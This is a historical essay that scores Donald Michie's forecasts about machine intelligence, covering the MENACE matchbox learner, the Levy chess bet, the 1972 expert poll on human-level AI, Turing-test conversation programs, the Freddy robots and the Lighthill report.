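# Donald Michie's predictions about machine intelligence, and how they turned out

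## Who Donald Michie was and how his predictions can be scored

Donald Michie (1923–2007) was a British researcher in artificial intelligence, which he preferred to call machine intelligence. He broke codes at Bletchley Park in the Second World War, trained as a geneticist, and from the 1960s ran one of the earliest machine intelligence laboratories, at Edinburgh. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, in *Donald Michie*, credits him, more than any other scientist, with establishing mainstream artificial intelligence in the United Kingdom. For some forty years he also predicted what machines would be able to do, and sometimes by when. He bet money on one of these forecasts. Others were closer to hopes, and one set of figures he published came from a poll of other computer scientists.

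### From codebreaking to conversation programs

Michie had a scholarship to study classics at Oxford when he arrived at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. There he met Alan Turing, the mathematician who had laid the foundations of computer science in 1936. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks in *Machine Learning Explained*, the two met every week in a local pub to play chess and discuss how a computer might play it, though they never got beyond pen-and-paper simulations. The statistician I. J. Good, who worked with Michie on the codebreaking machines, joined in the discussions about machines that think.

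Turing argued in a 1947 lecture that a program could get better at its task by accumulating experience, much as a person does, and this idea stayed with Michie for life. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Curriculum Vitae* for Michie, his conversations with Turing during and just after the war prompted all his later work on learning machines.

Michie took a doctorate in mammalian genetics in 1953 and moved to Edinburgh in 1958 as a senior lecturer in surgical science. He did not begin experiments on machine learning until 1960. He founded the university's Experimental Programming Unit in 1965 and became professor of machine intelligence in 1967. His group built the Freddy robots, and in 1973 he defended the field against a hostile report by the mathematician James Lighthill. From 1983 (his CV gives 1984) he helped to set up the Turing Institute in Glasgow, which worked with industry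 on programs that derive their rules from examples. His last project, which he described in Wheeler and Michie's *AI in the UK* (2001), was "Sophie", a program meant to chat with people in roughly the style of Turing's test.

### A learning machine made of matchboxes

In 1960 Michie was a lecturer in surgical science with little hope of getting time on a computer, so he built his first learning machine by hand. He called it MENACE, the Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine, and published a description in 1961. Noughts and crosses, which Americans call tic-tac-toe, is a game in which two players take turns marking a three-by-three grid, and the first to get three marks in a row wins.

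MENACE always moved first. Each matchbox stood for one position MENACE could face, with a drawing of that position on the front and coloured beads inside, one colour for each square it could move to. The operator found the right box, shook it and tilted it. A V-shaped partition caught one bead, and its colour decided the move. The box then stayed open until the end of the game.

Positions that differ only by a rotation or reflection of the board shared a box. Brooks calculates that this reduced the number of boxes needed from 2,201 to 304: one for the first move, 12 for the second, 108 for the third and 183 for the fourth. The fifth move needs no box, because only one square is left. Michie's own count, in *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (Michie, 1963), was 287 positions.

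The same paper gives the number of beads in each box at the start and how the operator changed it so that the machine learned. A first-move box started with four beads of each colour, a second-move box with three, a third-move box with two and a fourth-move box with one. If MENACE lost, the operator removed the bead it had drawn from each open box. If the game was tied, the operator put each of those beads back with one extra of the same colour. If MENACE won, the operator added three extra instead of one.

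In a short example game, MENACE's first box holds 12 beads, four each for a corner, the middle of an edge, and the centre. MENACE draws a bead for the top middle square, and its opponent takes the centre. Seven squares remain, but symmetry reduces them to four different moves, so the second box also holds 12 beads, three for each move. MENACE draws a bead for the bottom middle square. The opponent takes the top left corner and now threatens to complete a diagonal. The third box holds ten beads, two for each of the five empty squares, and only the two for the bottom right corner would block the threat. MENACE draws a bead for the bottom left corner instead, and the opponent completes the diagonal and wins.

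| MENACE's move | Chance before the game | Chance after this defeat | Chance if it had gone on to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top middle | 4 in 12 (33%) | 3 in 11 (27%) | 7 in 15 (47%) |
| Bottom middle | 3 in 12 (25%) | 2 in 11 (18%) | 6 in 15 (40%) |
| Bottom left | 2 in 10 (20%) | 1 in 9 (11%) | 5 in 13 (38%) |

Losing one bead nearly halves the chance of repeating the last move but cuts the chance of repeating the first by less than a fifth. Michie deliberately made the later boxes quicker to change, because the later a move comes in a game, the more likely it is to have decided the result. In a fourth-move box, where each move starts with a single bead, one defeat can remove a move for good.

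Michie played 220 games against MENACE over two days. Martin Gardner reported in *How to build a game-learning machine and then teach it to play* (1962) that the machine lost easily at first but was drawing consistently after the 20th game, which is the best anyone can do against a player who makes no mistakes. Michie then tried to trap it with unsound moves. These worked until the machine learned to answer them, and he gave up after losing eight games out of ten. Gardner wrote that MENACE had by then become a master player.

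That was probably too generous. Brooks simulated MENACE and never saw it do so well in so few games, and he reports that other people's simulations fell short too. What it learned depended heavily on the opponent it trained against. After about 200 games against a perfect opponent, it always drew with that opponent, but it had never won a game in training and so had learned little about winning. After 4,000 games against an opponent who moved at random, it beat that opponent 86% of the time but still lost 72% of its games against perfect play. Brooks suspects that Michie trained MENACE with carefully chosen games and then played rather loosely against it. Michie partly supports him by writing in his paper that learning against random play is enormously more difficult. When Michie ran a version of the machine on a Pegasus 2 computer against random play, it never became infallible, which he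 attributed to rewards and punishments that were too strong.

### Why harder games needed something else

MENACE began with random moves and no strategy, and it improved a great deal even though the only information it received was whether it had won, drawn or lost. This gave Michie good reason to believe that machines could learn.

But Michie also said that the method works only if the choice-points are few enough "for them to be individually listed", and in most interesting problems they are not. Gardner tried to design a matchbox machine for chess on the smallest board that keeps all the legal moves, and found even that far from feasible.

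Programs for larger games therefore rely on search. Michie (1973) explains the usual method in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*. The program looks ahead through its own possible moves, the replies to them, and so on, as far as is practical. It gives an approximate score to each position where it stops. Then it works backwards, assuming that each side always chooses its best move, and plays the move that leads to the best score.

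If a player has 30 choices at every turn, looking four turns ahead means considering 810,000 lines of play, and looking eight turns ahead means considering more than 650 billion. Michie called this rapid growth, known as the combinatorial explosion, the "natural enemy" of anyone working in the field. Because of it, a faster computer can look only a few turns further ahead.

His remedy was knowledge, which he illustrated with a puzzle from the American computer scientist John McCarthy. The puzzle asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chequerboard after two opposite corners are cut off. Trying out arrangements is hopeless, and gets worse as the board grows. But opposite corners have the same colour, so cutting them off leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Since every domino covers one square of each colour, no arrangement can work, on this board or on one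 of 80 squares by 80. Michie's chemical example came from DENDRAL, a program that identifies molecules from laboratory measurements. One compound had 11,428,365 possible structures. The program's stored knowledge of chemistry and one kind of measurement cut these to 22,366, and a second kind of measurement left one.

MENACE could not discover a fact like the one about the colours. As Brooks points out, it had no representation even of three in a row, so what it learned about completing one diagonal was stored in one box and did not help it complete a different row. When Brooks gave a random player two rules, to complete a row when possible and otherwise to block one, it immediately did as well against random opposition as MENACE did after 4,000 games. Michie knew of this limitation. In 1973 he described inductive generalisation, the step from particular cases to a general rule, as the most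 interesting and least well understood part of intelligence.

Later researchers avoided the listing problem by replacing the table of boxes with a neural network, which estimates good moves without an entry for every position. Brooks traces AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat human champions at the board game Go, directly back to the matchboxes. The principle was sound and extended to much harder games, but Michie could not have worked out from the matchboxes how many decades that would take.

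### Scoring a prediction

Scoring one of Michie's claims fairly requires knowing its date, its wording, any deadline he gave, and whether he was making the forecast himself or reporting what others thought. It also requires a description of what would count as fulfilment, based on the words he used and what they meant at the time. That description has to be settled before anyone looks at the outcome, or hindsight will make it too lenient or too strict. Each claim then gets one of five verdicts, based on the outcome as of December 2026.

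| Verdict | When a claim earns it |
|---|---|
| Right | The event happened by the deadline. If there was no deadline, it happened in the form the claim described. |
| Right but late | The event happened, but after the deadline. |
| Wrong | The deadline passed and the event has still not happened, or events contradicted the claim. |
| Still open | The event has not happened, and no deadline has passed. |
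| Too vague to score | Reasonable people could not agree on what would count as fulfilment. |

An undated prediction has an unfair advantage in scoring because it can never be late. In 1973 Michie wrote that complete "working models" of an intelligent system, at the most primitive level, "now seem not very far off". Five years would fit that phrase, and arguably so would twenty. Such a claim is evidence of his mood and the direction he expected, but only weak evidence of his sense of timing.

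Bets deserve the most weight. When Michie joined a wager against the chess master David Levy, the terms were fixed in advance, a chess match would settle it, and he would lose money if he was wrong. But a bet does not show how confident the bettor was, because someone who accepts even odds need only think the event more likely than not.

The 1972 poll shows what people in and around the field expected. In it, sixty-seven British and American computer scientists estimated when various goals might be reached. Michie, who published the results, called them samples of "subjective opinion" and warned that no objective basis for such forecasts yet existed. Any wrong forecasts in the poll count against him only where he made the same forecast in his own name.

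Research goals are hard to score because a researcher may miss one either because the science was harder than expected or because the money ran out. Michie said in 2001 that scientific politics had forced him to abandon the Freddy project at an early stage, so its unmet aims do not by themselves show that he misjudged the problem. Researchers seeking funds also have a reason to make a goal sound close. A stated goal should count as a forecast only where Michie said he expected to reach it.

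People also tend to remember and repeat the bold predictions. By 1968 The Spectator's *The brain game* was already blaming "overlarge claims" for some of the criticism of the field, and its example was a forecast several researchers had made in 1957, that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Cautious remarks from the same period attracted much less attention. Michie published about 170 papers and four books, but only a small part of that work contains predictions that can be scored. He also kept some expectations to himself. In the 2001 interview he said that his view of the future was "a good deal darker" than his co-author's, and that he saw little to gain from talking about it. Since nobody knows what a full list of his predictions would look like, a percentage of correct ones would mean very little, and it is more useful to judge each prediction separately.

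## Contests and a poll: chess, human-level machines and conversation

### The chess bet

In August 1968 Michie's department at Edinburgh held a conference on artificial intelligence. At a cocktail party there, John McCarthy, a professor at Stanford, played a friendly game of chess against David Levy, the 23-year-old Scottish champion, and lost. McCarthy said that within ten years a computer program would be able to beat Levy. Levy offered to bet him £500 that it would not, and Michie took half of McCarthy's side of the bet. This is Levy's own account, from Levy and Newborn's *The Levy Bet* (1982).

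Levy recalls in Chess.com's *The History of Computer Chess, Part 5* that he was earning £895 a year, so he was risking more than half his annual income. Michie was risking £250, which makes the bet the firmest dated claim he is known to have backed about what machines would do.

Accounts of the later stakes differ. According to Chesspedia's *Levy David Neil Lawrence*, the bet doubled to £1,000. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, it more than doubled when Michie, Seymour Papert of MIT and Ed Kozdrowicki of the University of California joined in. That conflicts with Levy's account, in which Michie was part of the bet from the start. Either Michie made a second bet, or the wiki wrongly lists his original share as a later one. By 1977 Creative Computing expected Levy to collect "several thousand dollars" the following year, which fits a total of more than £1,000 better than the original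 £500.

McCarthy and Michie bet that a program would beat Levy, a strong player but far from the best in the world. People also sometimes confuse this bet with a bolder forecast, made in 1957 by the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, that a computer would become world champion. Muehlhauser (2016) recounts Simon's forecast in a study of early AI predictions.

The Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* quotes Levy as writing that no program was good enough to make a formal match worthwhile until 1977. That December he beat Kaissa, the strongest Soviet program. He played the deciding match in Toronto in August 1978 against Chess 4.7, which ran on one of the most powerful mainframes of the day, and won by 3.5 points to 1.5. The bet was on a match, but Levy did lose one game, so a program had beaten him once by about the time the bet ran out.

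Levy went on accepting challenges and beat Cray Blitz in 1984. He lost in December 1989, when the Carnegie Mellon machine Deep Thought won all four games. By then he had not played seriously for more than ten years, and, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, Deep Thought's team had added 30 new terms to its evaluation of positions. With more practice, he might have held out a little longer, but probably not much, since Deep Thought had already beaten the Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen in 1988.

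McCarthy and Michie were therefore right but late. They had allowed ten years, and it took twenty-one.

Levy's own forecasts from 1973 have a mixed record by the same standard. He wrote that he would win the bet in 1978 and would still win if it ran for another ten years. Both forecasts were correct, the second by little more than a year. But he was also "tempted to speculate" that no program would earn the title of International Master, the rank below grandmaster, before the end of the century, and he thought an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. The forecast about the International Master title literally came true, because chess authorities do not give titles to programs. He was plainly talking about playing strength, though, and in that sense the forecast had failed by 1988.

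| Forecast | Deadline | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957: a computer will be world champion | 1967 | Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 | Right but late |
| McCarthy and Michie, 1968: a program will beat Levy | August 1978 | Deep Thought won a match in December 1989 | Right but late |
| Levy, 1973: he would still win with ten more years | August 1988 | No program had beaten him in a match | Right |
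| Levy, 1973: no program of International Master strength this century | 2000 | Deep Thought beat a grandmaster in 1988 | Wrong |
| Levy, 1973: an electronic world champion is science fiction | None | Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 | Wrong |

Levy predicted the next fifteen years more accurately than Michie, though Michie had a better idea of where computer chess was heading. Other experts also found prediction difficult. In 1984, thirteen years before a computer defeated the best human player, a panel at a computing conference could not agree on whether that would ever happen, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*.

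By 1989 Michie had become more cautious than Hans Berliner, a leading American computer chess researcher who was predicting that computers would outplay the world champion within four years. Keene (1989), in *Computer slayer*, quotes Michie's reply that the top machines, despite their speed, might still be vulnerable to "computer-hostile modes of play", which Levy had pioneered. That style failed for Levy nine months later, but Berliner's prediction was also wrong, as Deep Blue's victory came four years after his 1993 deadline.

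Deep Blue won mainly by calculating enormous numbers of positions, which fits poorly with Michie's argument that stored knowledge was the way to overcome the combinatorial explosion. Programmers did put chess knowledge into these machines, but raw speed took them further than he had expected. Deep Blue also undid many early researchers' hope that whoever understood great chess playing would have reached the core of human thought, because it could do nothing except play chess. Muehlhauser quotes a 1983 history of the field by Feigenbaum and McCorduck that describes this faith among the young scientists.

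### What sixty-seven computer scientists expected in 1972

Four years after the bet, Michie asked other people when they expected human-level machines. It was long unclear whether he had run the poll himself or only published it, and AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* left the question open. Powell (2023) settled it from the archives in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*. Michie wrote the questionnaire and tried it out in June 1972 at Villa Serbelloni in Italy, where ten people had met to discuss the social effects of machine intelligence. He gave each participant one copy for the first day and another for the last. He then sent the same questions to the sixty-seven computer scientists whose answers he published.

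The questionnaire asked how many years it would take to build a computing system with intelligence at the level of an adult human, on a scale from five to fifty years. It used the same scale for "significant industrial spin-off". Two more questions asked when machine intelligence and the study of the brain would each begin to contribute to the other. Respondents also said whether success would make human intellectual and cultural life wither, improve or stay the same, and how great the risk was of an eventual "take-over" by intelligent machines.

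Michie plotted the four sets of dates as curves on a small graph, without giving the numbers. *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (1973), by Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, has a clearer table of the answers on human-level intelligence. Muehlhauser gives the percentages from that table, which add up to 101 because of rounding.

| Time until adult human-level intelligence | Share of answers | Latest date implied |
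|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% | 1992 |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% | 2022 |
| More than 50 years | 42% | None |

AI Impacts says that almost all the participants expected to wait more than twenty years, but by these percentages more than a quarter chose twenty years or less.

Most of the working computer scientists polled in 1972 expected machine intelligence to enhance human culture. Of those who answered the question about machines taking control of human affairs, about half called the risk negligible. Most of the rest called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". The poll did not ask when or how a takeover might happen, so nobody can score those answers.

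The poll's figures came from people other than Michie, nearly three-quarters of whom chose a date more than twenty years away. Michie gave no date for human-level intelligence in the article that presented the poll, and wrote that the likely delay before simple laboratory systems reached "near-human intellectual performance" was "a topic for separate consideration". Powell nevertheless writes that Michie "made forecasts and quantified his predictions", and sees the survey as typical of a research establishment given to overoptimistic projections.

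Michie remained interested in forecasting. Powell found that when Michie planned an Edinburgh course on the philosophy and social effects of machine intelligence, he meant to cover its likely rate of development, and the only preliminary reading he recommended was the paper by Firschein and colleagues. They had asked experts when particular products would exist as prototypes and when they would go on sale. Their opening sentence describes machines as "still remote" from the complexity of human thought. Michie's choice of this paper suggests that he was not telling students to expect human-level machines soon.

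### Was the poll too optimistic?

Early AI researchers have a reputation for wild optimism, which some of them deserved. I. J. Good, Michie's friend from Bletchley Park, guessed in 1962 that machines would be taking over the hardest problems of science by 1978. In 1970 he moved the date for a machine far cleverer than any person to 1994, give or take ten years. Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation".

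These public statements come from people who chose to make predictions. Muehlhauser points out that the great majority of early publications in the field contain nothing about how fast it would advance, and that sceptics may have had less reason to write on the subject. A poll partly avoids this problem because it also collects the views of people who would never have volunteered a date.

Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, used the poll to argue that researchers had become fairly sober by 1972. The median answer was fifty years, longer than in almost every later survey she knew of. Those surveys typically gave thirty to forty years, even though their respondents had seen decades pass without success. In 2015, almost three-quarters of the 1972 answers had not yet been proved wrong. Grace also noted that the poll had more respondents than all the other pre-2005 predictions in the main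 collection of AI forecasts combined.

She also cautioned that respondents seem to have had only five answers to choose from, with nothing between twenty years and fifty. Someone who expected a wait of thirty-five years may have rounded up, so the median could be later than what the respondents had in mind. A "fifty-year" answer was therefore not a precise forecast of 2022.

That date has also passed since Grace wrote. The questionnaire did not define "intelligence at adult human level", so how the answers look now depends on what the phrase means. The natural reading is a machine that can do the range of intellectual work a capable adult can, to about the same standard. On that reading, no machine came close in 1992. The best language models of 2022 could write fluent prose and useful computer code, but they made elementary mistakes in reasoning and could not be left to carry out a long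 piece of work. The 59% who expected human-level machines within fifty years were too early.

By late 2026 the comparison is much harder, because AI is far above the ordinary adult in some kinds of thinking and below a competent employee in others. In mathematics, AI systems can write long proofs of theorems that few people could prove, and a computer can check every step. Very few of the sixty-seven can have imagined that a system would do this and people would still disagree about whether it had reached the level of an adult human.

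This is still open to argument, because in open-ended research AI systems still tend to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and have trouble picking out the findings that matter. Many adults would do no better, but judging what is important is a large part of what people usually mean by intelligence.

On the stricter reading, human-level intelligence had not arrived by December 2026, so the 59% were wrong. The 42% were right about the first fifty years and made no further prediction to check. Someone who thinks the systems of 2026 are good enough would say instead that the 59% were right that human-level intelligence would arrive but expected it too early, the fifty-year group by only four years.

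Grace's argument mostly survives. Only 42% of the answers give dates that are still in the future, down from nearly three-quarters in 2015, so the group did lean towards optimism. But the median guess, fifty years from 1972, fell in the period when machines began to rival people across a wide range of intellectual work. That is impressively close for a guess made when computers filled rooms, even if the coarse scale helped. The credit belongs to the respondents, though Michie deserves some for asking the question, since nobody is known to have put it to a group of experts again until 2005.

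### A machine that can chat

Michie's late work concerned the narrower goal of machines that could hold a conversation. In 1950 Turing had proposed an imitation game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years machines would play it well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of guessing right after five minutes.

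When the fifty years were up, Michie thought that business was reviving the imitation game, because companies wanted programs that could talk to their customers. In *Return of the Imitation Game* (Michie, 2001), he listed the minimum that such a program must simulate. It needs what he called a "profile": a birthplace, an age, a job, family, friends and hobbies, along with a consistent personality that shows in its likes, pet theories, jokes and fears. It has to remember its partner and the gist of their earlier conversations. At each stage it should have a main goal, such as selling something or finding something out, but it must be ready to drop that goal and just chat whenever rapport begins to fail.

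The list was based on Michie's belief that people do not reason while they chat, because they do not have time. He thought they retrieve stock lines and rebuttals and put them together "Lego-like on the fly". On a later web page about Sophie, his conversation program, he compared this with lightning chess, in which a master has about five seconds a move and plays from a large memory of patterns. If he was right, a program with enough patterns and a good way of matching them to the context could hold a human-level conversation for a short time without doing anything that deserves to be called thinking.

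The journal published two anonymous referees' reports alongside Michie's article. Both referees liked it but had doubts. The first accepted that a machine would probably have to chat to pass a strict version of Turing's test, but did not think chatting was "anywhere near sufficient". This referee also thought Michie was too hopeful about Turing's older plan for a "child machine", which would gather knowledge, integrate it and then learn from teaching as a child does. Michie had written that the first step, gathering knowledge, "does not look in too bad shape". The referee replied that acquiring knowledge requires already having a great deal of it, and doubted that Sophie would soon understand language well enough for anyone to teach it.

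The second referee wanted results and asked whether Sophie would pass Turing's numerical test. The referee also asked how the program would get back from small talk to business, because a sales agent shouldn't start chatting at the "take it or leave it" moment of a negotiation.

On his later page, Michie wrote that Sophie could keep up a conversation for ten minutes or so, provided that the human partner was not "too tricky or adversarial". That is a large condition, because an interrogator in Turing's game tries to catch the machine out. The page also mentions a plan to put a new version of Sophie into use early in 2006, but Michie gave no date for human-level conversation. His next task was to automate the writing of the "large masses of everyday knowledge" that longer conversations would need.

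For some years the best conversation programs were of Sophie's general kind. One of them, Kuki, won the best-known annual Turing test contest five times between 2013 and 2019 (Bawagan, 2021). Its developer, Steve Worswick, had written more than 350,000 rules for it by hand over fifteen years, and he said it did not really understand what people asked it. In 2014 another program convinced 30% of the judges at a contest that it was human by posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its bad grammar and the gaps in its knowledge. Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at Toronto, complained that year that the test rewarded "cheap tricks".

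Systems that learned from huge amounts of text then overtook the hand-written ones. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran two experiments close to Turing's original design, one with undergraduates and one with people recruited online. Each interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine simultaneously for five minutes, then decided which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, interrogators picked it as the human 73% of the time, so they were right in only 27% of cases, far below Turing's limit of 70%. Meta's Llama 3.1, with the same instructions, scored 56%, and ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s, scored 23%.

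Turing's prediction came true about a quarter of a century late. Michie had set no deadline, but the experiments bear on his list of requirements. Without the persona, GPT-4.5's score fell from 73% to 36%, although the model and its knowledge were the same, which is good evidence for Michie's point about the profile. He was wrong about where the rest would come from. He expected people to write the patterns with steadily better tools, but the successful systems learned theirs from text that nobody had written for the purpose.

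The first referee's main objection has also held up well. GPT-4.5 could pass for a person in a five-minute chat, but it could not do the range of intellectual work a capable adult can.

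## Laboratory robots and the dispute with James Lighthill

### One program with seven abilities

Michie's largest project at Edinburgh was a robot that could see and handle things. He wanted it to test ideas for what he called an integrated cognitive system, a single program that perceives, plans, acts, recovers from failure and learns. He proposed such a system in *Nature* in 1970 and returned to it there in February 1973, in the article that contained the opinion poll. Michie wrote that even a laboratory "working model" would have to do seven things:

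1. form an internal representation of its surroundings, covering whatever matters for the task;
2. use that representation to make plans;
3. look or feel at chosen moments, and pick a branch of the plan according to what it finds;
4. recover when an action fails;
5. cope with complex and ill-structured surroundings;
6. accept new goals and work out its own way of reaching them;
7. use its record of failures and successes to revise and extend the representation by induction.

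However good a program was, he did not count it as artificial intelligence unless it could do most of these things. His example was the guidance software that took Apollo astronauts to the Moon and back. He called it "an acknowledged masterpiece" but gave it a significant mark only for the third requirement. A few simple equations described everything in its world, and programmers had written a routine for every probable situation, so it never needed to plan.

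Walking to the tobacconist and back is much harder for a machine. Someone may have blocked the stairs or locked the front door, it may be raining, and there are other people about. Nobody can write a routine in advance for every combination.

Michie thought people underestimate such errands because everyone is an expert at them. Amateur chess players can tell that grandmaster chess is deep, but no human is an amateur at finding a way around or fitting objects together, because people practise these skills for most of their waking lives and stop noticing them. This was one of the best judgements in the article, since a machine beat the world chess champion in 1997 and the trip to the tobacconist is still difficult for machines.

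Michie used a problem from his colleague Robin Popplestone to show how quickly the difficulties start. A robot that can neither see nor feel operates in a world with two places, "here" and "there". It can pick up, let go and move. Everything "here" is red, and the robot has to get something red to "there". The answer is to let go, go "here", pick something up and go "there". But to prove by formal logic that this works, the program also needs statements of everything that each action leaves unchanged. Michie wrote that these statements, called frame axioms, made automatic reasoning intractable even in this toy world.

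He was nevertheless hopeful. He wrote that each of the seven abilities could "now be found in one or another experimental system", and that some systems had most of them. A robot at the Stanford Research Institute, for example, could plan how to push boxes between rooms and store successful plans for later use. He concluded from this that complete primitive models "now seem not very far off", although he admitted that induction was still poorly understood.

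Michie gave a figure in years only when discussing a Mars rover, which both American and Soviet space scientists were considering. He described a ten-year programme of machine intelligence research as a necessary first step. A rover that explored by itself, and assembled and used its own instruments, would need all seven abilities.

### What Freddy could do

According to *Robot memories* (2009), by team member Pat Ambler, Michie's group first tried simulating the real world, then decided it would be easier to build a robot and use the real one. The first Freddy, from 1969, pushed its own round platform about with small wheels and saw through a camera pointed at a slanted mirror. Michie's partner, Jean Hayes, called it the arthritic Lady of Shalott, after Tennyson's heroine who sees the world only in a mirror.

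Its successor, Freddy II, had a hand that hung from a bridge over a moving table. The hand gripped objects between two upright plates, and sensors measured the force. In about a year, the team wrote a program that could assemble a toy from a heap of wooden parts. *A Versatile Computer-Controlled Assembly System* (1973), by Barrow, Brown and three colleagues, describes what people had to teach the program and what it did on its own.

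An operator first put each part under the overhead camera, several times for every position in which it could rest. The program described each view by its holes and the straight and curved pieces of its outline, and adjusted the description as it processed more pictures. To recognise a part later, it searched for a set of matching features that were consistent with one another, so it could often succeed with an imperfect picture. The operator also typed commands for picking up the part, turning it over if necessary and setting it down in a standard position. Teaching it half a dozen new parts took about two hours, and writing the instructions for assembling them took about four more.

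Freddy then worked alone. It picked out any parts it recognised and tried to pull the rest of the heap apart by grasping something that stuck out. If that failed, it grabbed the heap about halfway up, and as a last resort it ploughed its hand through it. Once it had laid out all the parts, it assembled them entirely by touch. To fit an axle into a hole, it pushed, drew back and tried again in a small spiral until the axle went in.

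Freddy could build a peg with rings, a toy car or a toy ship in an hour or two, and it succeeded about nine times out of ten. It could also sort the mixed parts of the car and the ship and build both, taking up to 150 pictures. The University of Edinburgh's *Edinburgh Freddy Robot (Mid 1960s to 1981)* gives about 16 hours for the two together, far longer than expected from the team's own figures for single toys. Either way, Freddy was slow, but the result was remarkable for a computer with about 0.4 megabytes of memory.

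Freddy was much less general than it looked. Its parts had to be rigid, pale and easy to tell apart on a dark table. If it dropped a part during assembly, it could not recover, because the assembly half of the program was mostly a fixed list of movements. Barrow and Brown also report that it did no planning, apart from choosing an empty space to put something down. They thought their field had paid too much attention to planning and too little to "doing".

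### Lighthill's case and Michie's answers

Meanwhile, the Science Research Council, which had helped fund Michie's department, was receiving more and more requests for money for artificial intelligence. It asked James Lighthill, a distinguished applied mathematician at Cambridge with no background in the field, for an independent view. He finished his survey in July 1972. The council published it with comments from four scientists, including Michie, in Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues' *Lighthill Report* (1973).

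Lighthill divided the field into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as reading print or assembling products. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. He thought both were respectable, though disappointing. Between them lay category B, "Building Robots", which also covered programs that played chess or solved puzzles. Its main justification was as a bridge between the other two, and he thought it was failing in that role. He also mentioned a theory, which he called highly uncertain, that men built robots and did other creative work to make up for being unable to give birth.

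Michie replied that Lighthill had confused the equipment with the science. Engineers build wind tunnels to test theories of aerodynamics, and those theories, not the tunnels, connect aircraft design with the study of bird flight. In the same way, he said, robots test a theory of intelligence that could apply to both machines and brains. He admitted that the theory was still primitive. His reply answered the charge that the robots had no purpose, but it left open whether they were producing the theory.

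In *What is science for?*, the historian Jon Agar (2020) found that in 1964 Michie had drawn the council a map of the field very similar to Lighthill's, with a question mark on the bridge between computing and brain research. Agar concludes that Lighthill must have based his categories on Michie's map, directly or indirectly.

Lighthill's main technical argument was about the combinatorial explosion, which he expected to get worse as a program's store of knowledge grew. A method that works on a table top may therefore be useless in a larger world. Lighthill observed that programs avoided the explosion only when people gave them detailed knowledge of one problem. In chess, he wrote, "the intelligence contribution is human", and the computer added speed and reliability. He greatly admired a program by Terry Winograd of MIT that could converse about toy blocks, but he expected the explosion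 to defeat attempts to extend it to a much wider subject.

Michie acknowledged the problem, which he called his field's natural enemy. In his reply, he listed ways to prune a search and to learn from examples. He had also mentioned, in *Nature*, Arthur Samuel's draughts program, which learned to play far better than Samuel. The program was a good answer to the idea that a machine can only return what its programmer puts in, but it was an example from a single board game. Lighthill was right that nearly all the programs he had seen depended on hand-written knowledge, but he was wrong to treat that dependence as a permanent limit on machines.

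Michie also objected to how Lighthill had gathered his evidence. Lighthill listed leading Americans such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky among the people who had helped him, but Michie said Lighthill had only read their publications and had not asked for their opinions. The United States was devoting at least twenty times as much effort to the field as Britain. Michie also suggested that Lighthill should have asked to see the robot work when he visited Edinburgh. These complaints were fair, but better consultation would not have made the robots more capable.

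Michie asked for an American computer, the PDP-10. Most American laboratories used it, and without one, British researchers could not run the programs their colleagues were sharing. He also wanted Britain to develop its own compatible software, with the project at full speed by around 1977. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex who defended basic research in the field, agreed about the computer but thought much British work was about seven years behind that of the main American laboratories. Michie disputed this gap.

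In June 1973 the BBC recorded a debate on the dispute for television at the Royal Institution in London. Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory spoke against Lighthill, whose position gave the programme its title, *Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*. Lighthill was very pessimistic about giving robots anything like human intelligence, even with the largest computers. In his notes for the debate, *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), McCarthy argued much as Michie had in print. He defined artificial intelligence as the study of intellectual mechanisms in their own right, and complained that Lighthill had not considered this idea even to refute it.

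### What happened at Edinburgh

Michie's department was in trouble before the report. Gregory, who had handled much of its administration, left in 1970, and the remaining researchers argued over who should take on his duties and who could use the computers. One of them, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, sided with Lighthill in print. He saw computers mainly as a tool for understanding the mind, and he coined "cognitive science" in his comments on the report. He left for Sussex in 1974. Bushell (2025) bases this account on archives in *Brain boxes* and writes that British funding for basic research in the field dried up quickly after the report.

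Agar accepts that people have blamed Lighthill for this decline, but he explains Lighthill's motives differently. Throughout his career, Lighthill believed that the best research stayed close to practical problems, and he judged artificial intelligence by that principle. Agar also shows that the council guided him before he began, so his report was less independent than it appeared. These findings don't make his technical arguments wrong, but they make it harder to treat the report as a neutral test of Michie's forecasts.

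Lighthill still defended his report in 1982, when he told the council's chairman that it had helped artificial intelligence at Edinburgh to flourish while Michie "moved to the sidelines". Robot research did continue there, though Michie turned to expert systems. Ambler recalls that the group got its American computer, a DEC-10, and developed a language called RAPT, in which people could tell a robot to align a peg with a hole instead of typing coordinates. Freddy was retired in 1980 and went to a museum.

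### Lighthill's own forecast

Lighthill also made predictions for roughly 1972 to 1997. He expected automation and brain research to advance wherever they stayed close to their practical or scientific subjects. He thought general-purpose robots would keep disappointing people and lose prestige, then funding, and that artificial intelligence would eventually split apart as a field.

Lighthill reported, with evident agreement, a common view that nobody in the twentieth century would develop a general system able to learn from a large body of knowledge. This view proved correct. Some scientists had written to him that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. These predictions failed, but they cannot count against Michie because Lighthill did not name the scientists.

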